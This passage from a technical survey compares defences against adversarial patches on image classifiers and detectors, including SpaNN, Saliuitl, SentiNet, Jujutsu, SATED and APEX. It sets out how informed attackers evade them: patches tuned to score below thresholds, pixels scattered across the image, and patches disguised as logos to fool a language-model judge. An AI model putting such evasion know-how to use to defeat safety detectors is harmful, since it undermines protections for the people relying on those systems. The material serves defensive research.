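These measurements do not show how often Hayes's defence or Themis would mark the wrong region. The four older defences in the comparison all search the image itself, without using the victim model's saliency or activations. Jing and colleagues tested LGS for detection accuracy but left it out of the comparison of masks.

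They also counted false positives only on images that contained a patch. The rate on clean images could be lower, because a clean image has no patch whose border the mask can overshoot. It could also be higher for methods with a relative scale. LGS, for example, divides every pixel gradient by the largest one in the image. Suppose a wall of ivy has a mean pixel gradient of 0.08. If a patch elsewhere in the photograph contains a black pixel next to a white one, the largest gradient is 1, so the normalised mean stays at 0.08 and LGS leaves the ivy unchanged. Without the patch, the largest gradient might be 0.6. The normalised mean would then be 0.08 / 0.6, or about 0.13, which is high enough for LGS to darken the ivy.

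The same scaling makes slightly blurred photographs more prone to false alarms. If blur spreads the strongest edge in the image evenly over two pixels, both pixels get a normalised gradient of 1. A single shadow edge like this has a window mean of 2/15, or 0.13, and LGS flags it, although a sharper version of the same edge would score only 0.07. Themis has a similar weakness because its threshold also depends on the strongest value in the image.

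A patch can also change which natural objects stand out on a saliency map. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) ranks the parts of an image by how strongly they support the model's output. In a clean photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, the people on board ranked in the top 2%. They dropped out of the top 2% after the researchers added a patch made by the method of Brown and colleagues. A detector that flags the top 2% would therefore have flagged the people only in the clean photograph.

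## Choosing the threshold, and attackers who know it

A detector needs a threshold between the scores of patches and those of natural regions such as shadows, hedges and birds. Where the two ranges overlap, no threshold separates them, and the defender can only choose whether to miss more patches or raise more false alarms.

### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a detector gives each image a single score. Five clean photographs score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and five patched photographs score 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The detector raises an alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold.

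| Threshold | Patches caught | Patches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of patches caught against the share of clean images flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the patched image scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 80%. The 98.6% for Z-Mask on APRICOT was also an area under an ROC curve.

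The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, but a defender has to choose one. If there are 10,000 clean images for every patched one, lowering the threshold from 6 to 3 catches another fifth of the patches and flags another two fifths of the clean images, which is about 20,000 more false alarms for each additional patch found. In most applications, only the part of the curve with very few false alarms is therefore useful.

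Measuring low false alarm rates takes many clean images. GAP, a benchmark of patched photographs, has only 22 clean images in one partition and 16 in another. A single false alarm raises the measured rate by 4.5 percentage points in the first and 6.3 in the second, so neither is large enough to distinguish a detector that flags 1% of clean images from one that flags 3%. Victorica and colleagues, who used both partitions, point out that having so few clean images makes the false alarm rate jump abruptly.

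Victorica and colleagues varied both of Themis's thresholds, β for single neurons and θ for windows, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which allows 361 combinations. They plotted only those that no other combination improved on in both kinds of error. The resulting curve shows what Themis could achieve with ideal tuning. A defender who has to choose β and θ before the attack will usually do worse.

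### Fixed, clean-data and per-image thresholds

A fixed threshold, the same for every image, is simple, but scores can change for reasons unrelated to patches. If a photograph is half as bright, its first-layer activations are roughly half as strong, and a patch that would have scored 20 scores only 10. A detector with a fixed threshold of 15 would miss the patch in the darker photograph, though it would have found it in the brighter one.

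A defender can instead derive the threshold from clean images, as Rossolini did for the *Fast Patch Detection Algorithm*. This lets the defender choose the false alarm rate directly. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean images' scores, about 1% of similar images will cause a false alarm. This estimate is rough if the calibration set is small. With 500 clean images, only about five score above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. It could be much higher if the camera later records different scenes.

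Themis and Jedi set a separate threshold for each image. For Themis, this solves the problem with brightness, because the maximum activation falls along with all the others in a dim photograph, so the same neurons stay above the threshold.

In *Saliuitl*, Victorica and colleagues nevertheless count per-image thresholds as fixed. The defence still applies a single threshold to each image and treats everything above it as suspicious. An attacker who knows how the threshold is set can work out its value for a given image.

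### What the image's own maximum hides

Let M be the feature map, with the activation M(i,j) in row i and column j. Themis and SpaNN both mark a neuron as important if its activation reaches a set share of the maximum:

M(i,j) ≥ β · max(M), with β between 0 and 1

The strongest neuron always satisfies this condition, because a non-negative max(M) is at least as large as β · max(M). The rule therefore marks at least one neuron in every image, so finding a suspicious neuron is not evidence of a patch. Only the number and arrangement of suspicious neurons can distinguish a clean image from an attacked one.

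A patch can reduce the number of important neurons. Suppose a clean map has 100 neurons, of which 10 have an activation of 10, 30 have 8, 40 have 6 and 20 have 3. A patch then raises the activation of nine neurons from 6 to 20. The table shows how many neurons the rule marks.

| β | Clean image (maximum 10) | Attacked image (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 9 |
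| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

The patch doubles the maximum and therefore the threshold, so most of the scene falls below it. At β = 0.5, the counts of neurons above the threshold differ by a factor of four. At β = 0.9, they are almost equal, and a detector that used only the count at this setting could barely distinguish the two images. The arrangement may still differ, since the nine neurons on the patch form a block and the ten in the clean image could be anywhere.

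Victorica and colleagues looked for this pattern in real images before designing SpaNN. They took 3,334 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and made three attacked versions of each, with one, two and four patches. They counted the important neurons in ResNet-50's feature maps at each β, and applied the same kind of rule to the entropy of small windows. For both measures, only some values of β separated clean from attacked images. But the curves for clean and attacked images had clearly different shapes over the full range of β, whatever the number of patches.

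They repeated the study on smaller samples from INRIA, Pascal VOC and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images. In all three, the number of important neurons began to fall at a lower β in attacked images than in clean ones, as in the invented example. The shapes of the curves varied, especially between victim models, so a value of β that works for one model may not suit another.

The published curves show the median and a band covering the middle half of the images. Even where the bands for clean and attacked images are far apart, half of the clean images lie outside their band, and some of those may look just like attacked ones. The study gives good reason not to rely on a single threshold, but it doesn't report a false alarm rate.

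### SpaNN: twenty thresholds instead of one

SpaNN uses the whole curve as its evidence:

1. Add up the feature maps of the victim model's first convolutional layer, so that each position has one activation.
2. Apply the rule above with 20 values of β: 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.95. This gives 20 binarised maps, which contain 1 for important neurons and 0 for the rest.
3. In each map, group neighbouring important neurons with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense areas and discards isolated points.
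4. Record four features for each map: the number of important neurons, the number of clusters, the average distance between neurons in the same cluster, and how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster.
5. Rescale each feature's 20 values to run from −1 to 1, and pass the 80 numbers to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.

DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, so SpaNN needs no assumption about the number of patches. Victorica and colleagues set DBSCAN to count only neurons directly beside, above or below each other as neighbours, and to require that a cluster contain a neuron with more than two marked neighbours. A line one neuron wide never counts as a cluster, because each neuron on it has at most two.

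A shadow edge can be three neurons wide in ResNet-50's first layer, which is enough to form a cluster. The distance feature can help here, because the network can learn from it that long clusters are usually harmless. A strip of 3 by 85 neurons and a square of 16 by 16 contain almost the same number, but the average distance between two neurons is about 28 in the strip and 8 in the square. The feature doesn't help distinguish a compact texture, such as a checked cushion, from a patch.

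Rescaling removes the absolute size of each feature, so the network can use only how the feature changes with β. Victorica and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset, and they describe this retraining as SpaNN's main limitation. They trained on clean images and images with a single patch. For INRIA, about 120 photographs and their attacked copies were enough.

SpaNN avoids having to choose the β at which a neuron counts as suspicious, but its network's score still needs a cut-off. Lowering that cut-off means fewer missed patches and more false alarms, as in the ROC example.

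### How accurately SpaNN detects patches

Victorica and colleagues compared SpaNN with Themis, Jedi and NAPGuard, an object detector trained to recognise only patches. They adapted Themis and Jedi to report an attack when covering or repainting a region changes the victim model's output. The table shows the percentage of images, half of them clean, that each detector judged correctly at its best setting. An attack counts as effective if it changed the classifier's label or made the object detector lose at least one object.

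| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one patch, effective | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, one patch, not effective | 96.4 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet, two patches, effective | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, four patches, effective | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |
| INRIA, one patch, effective | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| INRIA, one patch, not effective | 92.1 | 81.8 | 50.9 | 60.8 |

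Themis did slightly better than SpaNN in the first test, with 0.977 against 0.967. That test used one patch that controls the label, which is the situation Themis was designed for. Its accuracy fell to 63.9% when there were two patches. SpaNN's accuracy hardly changed with the number of patches, although it was trained only on single patches.

The largest differences are in the tests with patches that failed to fool the model. Themis and Jedi tend to miss these patches because removing them doesn't change the model's output. Jedi scored about 50% in these tests, no better than guessing. SpaNN doesn't use the model's output, so whether a patch fools the model makes little difference to its detection.

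The INRIA result for effective patches is reported to more decimal places than its sample size justifies. Only 22.9% of the attacks on the 288 test photographs were effective, which leaves 66 attacked images and 66 clean ones. SpaNN beat Themis by three images out of these 132. The ImageNet tests use tens of thousands of photographs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps there.

Accuracy on a half-clean test set is also a poor guide to the false alarm rate. SpaNN could score 96.7% by flagging no clean images and missing 6.7% of the patches, or by catching every patch and flagging 6.7% of the clean images. An even split would mean 3.3% false alarms, far too many where patches are rare. For the same reason, Themis's one-point lead does not show that it would raise fewer false alarms in use.

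Adding thresholds improved accuracy only up to a point. For single patches on ImageNet, counting effective and failed attacks together, accuracy was 93.4% with four thresholds, 96.6% with 20 and 96.9% with 50. On Pascal VOC, it rose from 88.0% with four to 95.7% with 20, then fell to 92.7% with 50. Victorica and colleagues suspect the network had begun to learn accidental details of its training images. Computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of thresholds, so they consider ten a good compromise.

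They also trained a version without patches, using clean images and random numbers in place of attacked images. With 20 thresholds, its accuracy for single patches on ImageNet was 93.8%, about three points lower than the standard version's. On Pascal VOC, accuracy fell by 11 points, and with a more natural-looking patch it was 71.7%. A defender who can't predict what patches will look like should expect results closer to these.

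### How much the arrangement adds

The supplement to *Saliuitl* tests whether the arrangement of the important neurons matters as well as their number. Victorica and colleagues retrained the detection network using only the count of important neurons at each threshold. For single patches on ImageNet, the complete defence restored the correct output in 88.1% of effective attacks, compared with 88.7% with all four features. The share of clean images with a lost prediction rose from 0.7% to 1.3%.

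In another version, they replaced the four features with the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each binarised map. In a map of zeros and ones, all four statistics depend only on the share of ones, although the paper treats them as distinct attributes. This version therefore also ignores how the ones are arranged. It performed about as well as the original, and did better against triangular patches on ImageNet, where it restored 59.6% instead of 50.7%, but it also lost more predictions.

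The count seems to provide most of the information, as long as the detector measures it at many thresholds. The arrangement helps modestly, and for single patches on ImageNet it mainly reduces lost predictions. The counts matter for natural textures because a dense hedge and a patch may both form compact clusters but are less likely to produce the same counts over the entire range of β.

### Saliuitl: falling thresholds

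SpaNN only raises an alarm. Saliuitl, by the same researchers, computes its detection score in nearly the same way and repairs the image only if the score reaches a cut-off called α*.

To repair an image, Saliuitl goes back through the thresholds from highest to lowest. At each one, it finds the clusters of important neurons, traces them back to the pixels in their receptive fields, inpaints those pixels and runs the victim model again. The mask of pixels to inpaint can only grow as the threshold β falls. Saliuitl stops once the mask would cover half the image or, for a classifier, as soon as the label changes.

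In the invented map above, every value of β from 0.95 down to 0.55 marks only the nine neurons on the patch, so Saliuitl would repaint the patch several times before changing any other part of the image. The label would probably change on the first attempt. A defence with a single threshold of 0.4 would have marked 49 neurons. Saliuitl also doesn't need to limit the patch's size or assume its shape, although Victorica and colleagues found triangular patches harder to remove.

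The stopping rule works less well on a clean image that has set off a false alarm. Saliuitl keeps enlarging the mask until the label changes, but the label is already correct, so the first change usually loses a correct prediction. The half-image limit offers some protection, because clean images have more important neurons at high thresholds and so reach the limit earlier. Victorica and colleagues found this difference especially large on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In the invented clean map, the search would end at β = 0.6, when 80 of the 100 neurons pass.

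When used with an object detector, Saliuitl adds newly found objects to the original list, so a false alarm is more likely to add a wrong box than to delete a correct one.

The threshold α* is the main protection for clean images. A higher value leaves more clean images untouched but lets more patches through. Victorica and colleagues tried 100 values and reported the best result for each type of attack, so Saliuitl's low rates of lost predictions partly reflect tuning that a defender could not do in advance. They also tuned the competing defences, which makes the comparison fairer but no more typical of real use.

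### Patches that stay near the threshold

So far the attacker has ignored the detector. An attacker who knows the threshold can instead aim for a patch that scores just below it. In the ROC example, suppose all five attacked images now score 5. A threshold of 6 misses every patch. To catch them, the defender has to lower the threshold to 5, which raises the false alarms from one in five clean images to two in five. If the attacker then gets the scores down to 4, the defender has to accept false alarms on three in five.

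The attacker only needs a patch that scores like the more suspicious clean photographs, because any threshold that flags the patch will flag those photographs too. Natural regions that score high, such as a hedge or a shop window, let the attacker use patches with higher scores. The false alarm rate the defender must accept to catch these patches therefore depends on how low a patch can score and still work.

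Some patches score low even when the attacker did not design them to, such as the untargeted patches that Hayes's defence often failed to remove. Making a patch stealthier does not always weaken it, as Zhang and colleagues found when they used a low-contrast patch against ASD with an ordinary detector.

Victorica and colleagues argue that using 20 thresholds makes evasion harder, since a patch that looks natural at one value of β may look abnormal at another. This is reasonable, but the network still combines all the evidence into one score, which an attacker with full access can try to lower. Tests are needed to determine how much of the patch's effect remains when an attacker does this.

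### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Hayes attacked his own defence, and it failed once the changed pixels no longer formed one compact region. The attacker in his test knew how the defence worked and could estimate its thresholds, but did not know their values. The attacker always changed 2% of the pixels, but within areas of different sizes. The attacks were on VGG-19 and aimed for a particular wrong label at 90% confidence.

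| Area containing the changed pixels | Attack success without the defence (%) | Attacked images restored by the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image (one solid patch) | 71.1 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 70.8 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 29.9 |
| Whole image | 80.5 | 4.6 |

As the attacker spread the pixels out, the attack became more successful against the undefended model, while the defence's recovery rate fell from 98.0% to 4.6%. Keeping the thresholds secret gave little protection.

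A perturbation scattered over the whole image is not a patch in the usual sense, and nobody could apply it to a scene with one sticker. Hayes replies that someone who uploads a picture to an online service controls all of it and has no reason to stay within a small area. The 5% row is probably more relevant for a camera that films printed stickers, and the defence held up fairly well there.

Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN against patches designed both to hide people from the YOLOv2 detector and to avoid detection by SpaNN. They used the INRIA photographs with one patch per person, and made five patches at each of seven levels of priority for avoiding SpaNN. SpaNN detected fewer patches as that priority rose. But at the levels where patches began to evade SpaNN, their effect on the undefended model fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The researchers conclude that SpaNN is robust,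 because a patch that avoids it loses much of its ability to hide people.

The same patches also evaded Jedi and Themis, although they weren't designed to. Both detectors' detection rates fell well below those reported in their own papers' tests against informed attackers. Part of this drop may be because both detectors also tend to miss patches that no longer work as attacks. NAPGuard was largely unaffected until the highest level of stealth, where its detection rate fell sharply, and further than SpaNN's.

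The test of Saliuitl used the same method and had a similar result. Victorica and colleagues report that an attacker with complete knowledge could reduce both detection and recovery, but only by making the attack significantly less effective. Most of the other defences also restored fewer images. The exception was Object Seeker, which covers large parts of the image in turn without looking for a patch, so the patch's pattern has little effect on it.

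In all three cases, the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack on it. This makes Hayes's negative result more convincing, because he had no incentive to break his own method. The favourable results for SpaNN and Saliuitl show that one kind of attack, on one dataset and one object detector, was much less effective when it also had to avoid detection. They are also averages over five patches, whereas a real attacker could make many and print the best.

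## Checking a suspicious region before removing it

When an adversarial patch and a natural region have the same saliency score, a second test can tell them apart if it measures a property that differs between them. Existing defences cover the region and check how the output changes, paste the region onto other photographs, or check whether its content belongs in the scene.

### Covering the region

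Themis covers each candidate region in turn and runs the victim model again. If f(x) is the model's output for the image x, and x₋c is the same image with candidate c covered, the defence raises an alarm when:

f(x₋c) ≠ f(x)

This occlusion test relies on the patch controlling the output, so it is good at ruling out busy regions that don't affect the output. A striped towel beside a dog may produce as dense a block of strong activations as a patch, but the label stays "dog" when the towel is covered.

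The predicted label can change when a real object is covered, not only when a patch is. Covering a toaster sticker changes "toaster" to "dog", and covering the dog's head in a clean photograph may change "dog" to "sheep". The change alone therefore doesn't identify the correct label. Small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bird in the sky, are especially likely to be mistaken for patches.

The defence in *Jujutsu* normally pastes a suspicious box onto other images before repainting it. To handle untargeted attacks, the researchers skipped that step, repainted the most salient box in every image and used the new label. This produced a false positive rate of 44% on clean images, whereas the full defence stayed below 2% on all four datasets in the main tests. The box covers about a fifth of the image, so it often hides most of a small object.

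A defence for an object detector could cover the suspicious region and check how the detected boxes change. Covering a patch that hides a person should make a new box appear, whereas covering a real person makes a box disappear. The defence could therefore remove a region only if covering it makes a new box appear, though it would then miss patches that create false objects.

Tests by Victorica and colleagues showed that the occlusion test also misses patches that don't change the predicted label. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 40%, but "dog" still leads with 50%. Covering the patch leaves the label as "dog", so the test raises no alarm. The same patch may succeed when the camera moves closer. Comparing probabilities instead of labels would reveal the drop from 40% to 1%, but covering natural regions also shifts the probabilities, so the defender would need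 another threshold.

### Pasting the region onto other images

SentiNet, the defence by Chou and colleagues, relies on universality. A universal patch can take over unrelated photographs, but most natural objects can't. The test has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments, classify each one separately, and note the two most confident labels other than the label of the whole image.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the image's label and keep the area above 15% of the maximum. Make two narrower masks by subtracting the corresponding areas for the two other labels.
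3. Paste the contents of each mask onto 100 clean held-out images, and count how many take the label of the suspicious image.
4. Paste an inert pattern, such as random noise, in the same shape onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
5. Compare the count and the confidence with a boundary calculated from clean images.

The subtraction in step 2 is meant to remove the photographed object from the mask. In one example, the Grad-CAM map covered both an adversarial sticker and the face next to it, and the subtraction left a mask that fitted the sticker.

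Step 4 corrects for the region's size. A large region can change the label the model gives another photograph just by covering the object in it. Noise of the same shape covers just as much but adds little evidence for any label. If the model remains confident with the noise in place, the original object is still visible, so any label change caused by pasting in the region must come from its content.

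The following invented results show how the two numbers work together.

| Region pasted onto 100 clean images | Images that take its label | Average confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face, 5% of the image | 4 | 0.85 |
| Dog that fills 60% of the image | 75 | 0.20 |
| Universal toaster patch, 10% of the image | 93 | 0.80 |
| Patch made for a single image, 5% of the image | 2 | 0.85 |

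The dog's face changes few labels because the castle or bicycle in the other photograph is still visible enough to classify. The toaster patch changes most labels. A threshold of 50 changed labels, used alone, would also flag the large dog, but the classifier's low confidence when noise fills the same region shows that the region mostly hides the other images.

To draw the boundary, Chou and colleagues plot the clean images by confidence and count. They fit a curve through the highest counts at each confidence level and treat a new image as attacked if it lies too far above the curve. The permitted distance also comes from clean images, so SentiNet needs no examples of patches.

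The table shows their main results. The detection rate includes only attacks that fooled the victim model.

| Victim model and attack | Attacks detected (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, toaster patch | 98.5 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16 on video, printed toaster patch | 93.7 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16 for face recognition, trigger | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN for road signs, trigger | 85.0 | 13.1 |

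In the last two rows, the attacker had tampered with the model so that it would respond to a small trigger, such as a yellow flower on a stop sign. Chou and colleagues attribute the poor result on road signs to a coarse Grad-CAM map of 12 by 12 cells, which left unrelated parts of the image in the mask.

The video showed a banana, with the patch beside it in 541 frames and without it in 610. SentiNet wrongly flagged about 60 of the clean frames. A majority vote over every ten frames gave the right result throughout, both with and without the patch, but the video shows only one scene. If a natural object causes a false alarm in one frame, it may well do so in the next nine, in which case a vote would not help.

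The ImageNet patches covered about a quarter of the picture. *Jujutsu* reports that against patches covering 5 to 7%, SentiNet detected only 73.0% of the attacks and flagged 7.7% of the clean images. The paper attributes this to the subtraction step, which can delete the patch if it lies in an area that also supports another label. This is probably not the whole explanation, because SentiNet also tests the original mask. But that mask is larger, so it may hide more of the held-out images and reduce the confidence measured with noise. The smaller patches may also have had less influence on the held-out images.

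Very large patches cause the opposite problem because they hide so much of the held-out images that the confidence with noise drops, as it does for the large dog. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image could fall below the boundary and still succeed 90% of the time.

They also tried to make patches that fool the model without showing up on the Grad-CAM map. They produced 40 patches for each of several weightings of the two goals and put each patch on 100 images. At the best weighting, the patches did both only about 10% of the time. This supports their claim that a universal patch is hard to hide from Grad-CAM, though a more persistent attacker might find a better method.

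### Patches made for a single image

In the last row of the invented example, a real patch gets about the same score as a dog's face. An attacker who targets one photograph needs only enough evidence to change that photograph's label. If "banana" leads "toaster" by 10 points, a patch that adds 12 points to "toaster" is enough. The same patch fails on a photograph where "castle" leads "toaster" by 30. A universal patch has to overcome the larger lead too, so it must be far stronger than most images require.

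A patch made for a single image can also depend on its exact position and surroundings. In the first LaVAN experiment, moving the patch by one pixel restored the original label. A Grad-CAM mask that cuts off the edge of such a patch could disable it before the test begins.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that these patches may be a challenge for SentiNet, since its last stage relies on successful attacks also working on other images. They suggest looking at the model's internal activations instead, but did not test this. This weakness is most serious for uploaded files, since a printed sticker has to keep working when the angle and lighting change, which makes it more likely to work on other images too.

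Failed attacks can also go undetected. If a toaster patch leaves the label "dog" unchanged, SentiNet counts how many held-out images the model labels "dog" when the patch is added, but the patch makes the model label them "toaster". Chou and colleagues propose repeating the test with the model's second and third most likely labels, but report no results. This could expose failed attacks, which the occlusion test cannot detect by comparing labels.

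### Combining the transplant with repainting

*Jujutsu* uses fewer held-out images than SentiNet and chooses more carefully where to paste the region:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map and replace each value with the average over a square of 51 by 51 pixels.
2. Draw a box 102 pixels wide around the highest point.
3. Choose two held-out images at random, and paste the contents of the box over the least salient area of each.
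4. Continue only if both images take the label of the suspicious image.
5. Repaint some or all of the pixels in the box with a generative model and classify the image again. If the label changes, report an attack and use the new label. Otherwise, cancel the alarm.

In a test with patches covering 10% of ImageNet photographs, the averaging in step 1 raised the detection rate from 91.9% to 98.4%.

Step 3 pastes the suspicious region over the least salient area of a held-out image, to keep a harmless region from changing the label just by covering the main object. In one example, part of a photographed bear covered the main object of a held-out image, and the classifier labelled the image "sloth bear". When the researchers pasted the same region over the least salient area, the label did not change to "sloth bear". Across ImageNet, choosing the position this way reduced false alarms from 2.9%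 to 1.6%.

The next table gives averages for patches covering 5, 6 and 7% of the image, with every pixel in the box repainted in step 5.

| Dataset | Detected after transplant (%) | Clean images flagged after transplant (%) | Detected after repainting (%) | Clean images flagged after repainting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 96.9 | 4.0 | 96.9 | 1.7 |
| ImageNette (10 kinds of object) | 99.9 | 8.8 | 99.7 | 0.9 |
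| CelebA (faces) | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 99.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 0.2 |

The object datasets have more false alarms because the box may contain a complete object, such as a small bird, which keeps its label when pasted elsewhere. In the face and scene photographs, the box usually holds only part of what the classifier needs. On CelebA, the defence detected only 69.1% of the smallest patches, which is below its average for that dataset.

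The dog's face example does not generalise to every natural object. In one false alarm, the box in a clean photograph contained a Chihuahua. The defence pasted the contents of the box into a photograph of a dowitcher, a wading bird, and the classifier labelled the combined picture "Chihuahua". A distinctive natural object can therefore determine another image's label, as an adversarial patch can, especially if the box contains the whole object.

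A larger box detects more patches but causes many more false alarms. With a box 78 pixels wide, the defence detected 91.9% of patches and flagged 0.08% of clean images. At 122 pixels, it detected 99.1% and flagged 7.8%. Using more held-out images reduces false alarms but detects slightly fewer patches. The false alarm rate was 4.8% with one image, 1.8% with two and 0.8% with three, while detection fell from 98.8% to 96.4%. More than a third of the false alarms with one image remained with two, which suggests that some natural objects dominate many different photographs.

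Repainting only part of the box can also help distinguish a patch from an object. When many pixels are missing, a dog often remains recognisable, but a patch tends to stop working. With a random 25% or 50% of the box around the Chihuahua repainted, the classifier still labelled the image "Chihuahua", so the defence cancelled the alarm. At 75%, the classifier no longer recognised the dog, and the false alarm remained.

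On ImageNet as a whole, repainting half the pixels instead of all of them reduced false alarms from 1.7% to 1.0%, but also lowered detection from 96.9% to 93.6%. With only a quarter repainted, detection fell to 53.7%, because too many patches still worked.

An attacker can exploit partial repainting by training a patch to still work after losing half its pixels. Such patches succeeded in about 28 to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset. Repainting the whole box is safer because it cut the average success rate from 48% to 22%, though it causes slightly more false alarms.

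Patches designed to avoid the saliency map had an average success rate of 4.9% instead of 99%. But the researchers had to simplify this attack by averaging 5 noisy copies for each map instead of 50. Even then, one patch took about 18 days to compute, and they estimated that the full version would take about 540 days. The attack therefore needs a lot of computation, but it might still work for an attacker with more computing power.

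In a video of a mobile phone, the defence detected 95.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 3.0% of the clean frames when half the pixels were repainted. When all of them were repainted, detection stayed the same but false alarms rose to 5.5%. The generative model had more to reconstruct in this test because the researchers had enlarged the box for a bigger printed patch.

### Judging whether the region belongs in the scene

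The occlusion and transplant tests measure how a region affects the victim model. SATED, the defence by Jing and colleagues, instead relies on a patch being out of place. In a street scene, for example, a square of coloured noise in front of a coat is out of place, but a face above a collar is not.

SATED gives the image to Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, with a four-part prompt that first describes a patch as a small region that is meant to mislead a vision system, has no meaningful connection to the scene and differs from it in style. The model must then search the whole image for such regions. For each one, it must describe what the region shows and how it relates to its surroundings, and reconsider whether the region is a patch if it finds a connection. Finally, it must return an explanation, the position of each remaining patch and an instruction for removing it. A segmentation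 model traces the outlines, and an image generator repaints the area. The researchers did not train any of these models on patches.

Jing and colleagues tested how much the third part contributes by removing it and measuring false positives on pedestrian photographs with four different patches. The pixel figures are the share of the mask outside the patch, and the image figures are the share of images with noticeable false positives.

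| Patch | Pixels, without the check (%) | Pixels, with the check (%) | Images, without the check (%) | Images, with the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur | 4.42 | 3.70 | 5.21 | 4.86 |
| Shaymin | 6.73 | 2.51 | 3.82 | 2.43 |
| P2 | 2.13 | 1.52 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| P3 | 3.25 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 0.35 |

The check reduced the share of wrong pixels for every patch but had little effect on whole images. If there were 288 test images, it cleared one for Ivysaur, four each for Shaymin and P3, and none for P2.

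SATED had few false positives even without this step, far fewer than the four older defences on the Cityscapes street scenes. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, probably the model's general ability to recognise objects and the description of a patch, which already mentions meaning. The experiment doesn't show whether the check also wrongly dismisses real patches, because the results with and without it include only false positives.

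The table below gives the complete system's results in the wider comparison.

| Dataset and patch | Images with noticeable false positives (%) | Share of mask outside the patch (%) | Patches found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, Flower | 1.04 | 1.35 | 84.8 |
| INRIA, Ivysaur | 4.86 | 3.70 | 64.7 |
| INRIA, P1 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 81.4 |
| Cityscapes, noise-like patches | 0.00 | 0.42 | 100 |

SATED rarely repaints the wrong area, but it missed more than a third of the Ivysaur patches. Ivysaur is a cartoon creature, and cartoons on shirts are a normal sight in a street. An attacker could exploit this by disguising a patch as a logo or poster. A harmless picture stuck in an odd place could also cause a false alarm.

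The written explanations may help a person review the result. The model's explanation for one street scene described colourful shapes that overlapped the pedestrians and did not represent any real object. An explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model produced its result, so a reviewer still has to look at the region. Jing and colleagues report that an attack designed against SATED had almost no effect, but the language model is also a neural network, and an attacker could target how it determines what belongs in a scene.

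### Checking the outline of the region

APEX, the system by Wang and colleagues, looks for agreement between two image measures and the outline of a separate object. It does not consider meaning or test the region's influence on the model.

APEX searches only inside the boxes that the object detector returns at the lowered confidence threshold of 0.1. These boxes included 96.8% of the people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO, so APEX may never examine a patch on one of the others. Inside each box, it does the following:

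1. Blur the image and compute the mutual information between neighbouring blocks, which measures how well the pixel values in one block predict those in the next. Increase the result where the local entropy is high. This gives the blur map.
2. Find places where the strength or direction of edges changes abruptly, at three image sizes. This gives the boundary map.
3. Average the two maps, mark the highest 15% of values and remove small specks.
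4. Divide the image into objects and surfaces with SAM, a general segmentation model, and keep each segment if marks cover more than 70% of it.
5. Enlarge the resulting mask slightly and fill it with LaMa, an inpainting model that continues the surrounding lines and textures.

Wang and colleagues explain that a patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings, but their printed formula gives the highest scores where mutual information is high. The method may still work because of how they estimate mutual information. In a small, busy block with 256 possible grey levels, almost every pair of values occurs only once, so the estimate is high even for two blocks of unrelated noise. The blur map may therefore mostly mark busy areas, much like an entropy map.

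Step 3 marks 15% of the pixels in every box, including boxes on clean images. APEX then depends on speck removal and the 70% rule to leave a clean image unchanged. Scattered marks on a coat will not fill a segment, but marks on a detailed badge or a patterned bag might.

Recall, the share of patches located with an intersection over union above 0.5, ranged from 62.3% for one natural-looking patch to 82.4% for a noise-like one. The researchers also switched off each map in turn. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, both in percent.

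| Patch type | Complete APEX | Without the boundary map | Without the blur map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like | 82.4 / 5.6 | 93.7 / 24.0 | 61.9 / 1.3 |
| Natural-looking | 67.8 / 11.5 | 76.2 / 32.8 | 53.6 / 6.0 |
| Infrared | 66.4 / 19.5 | 68.2 / 35.9 | 60.1 / 12.6 |

The blur map finds most of the patches but also marks many natural regions. Adding the boundary map as a second test removes many of these false positives, but it also removes some real patches.

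These false positive rates are not comparable with SATED's. Wang and colleagues count an image as a false positive only if the wrongly marked pixels exceed a limit, set at 1, 3 or 5% of the image. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a repainted face of 40 by 50 pixels covers 0.65% of the image, so it would not count at any of these limits. Under Jing and colleagues' rule, the same face would count if the image also contained a correctly masked patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

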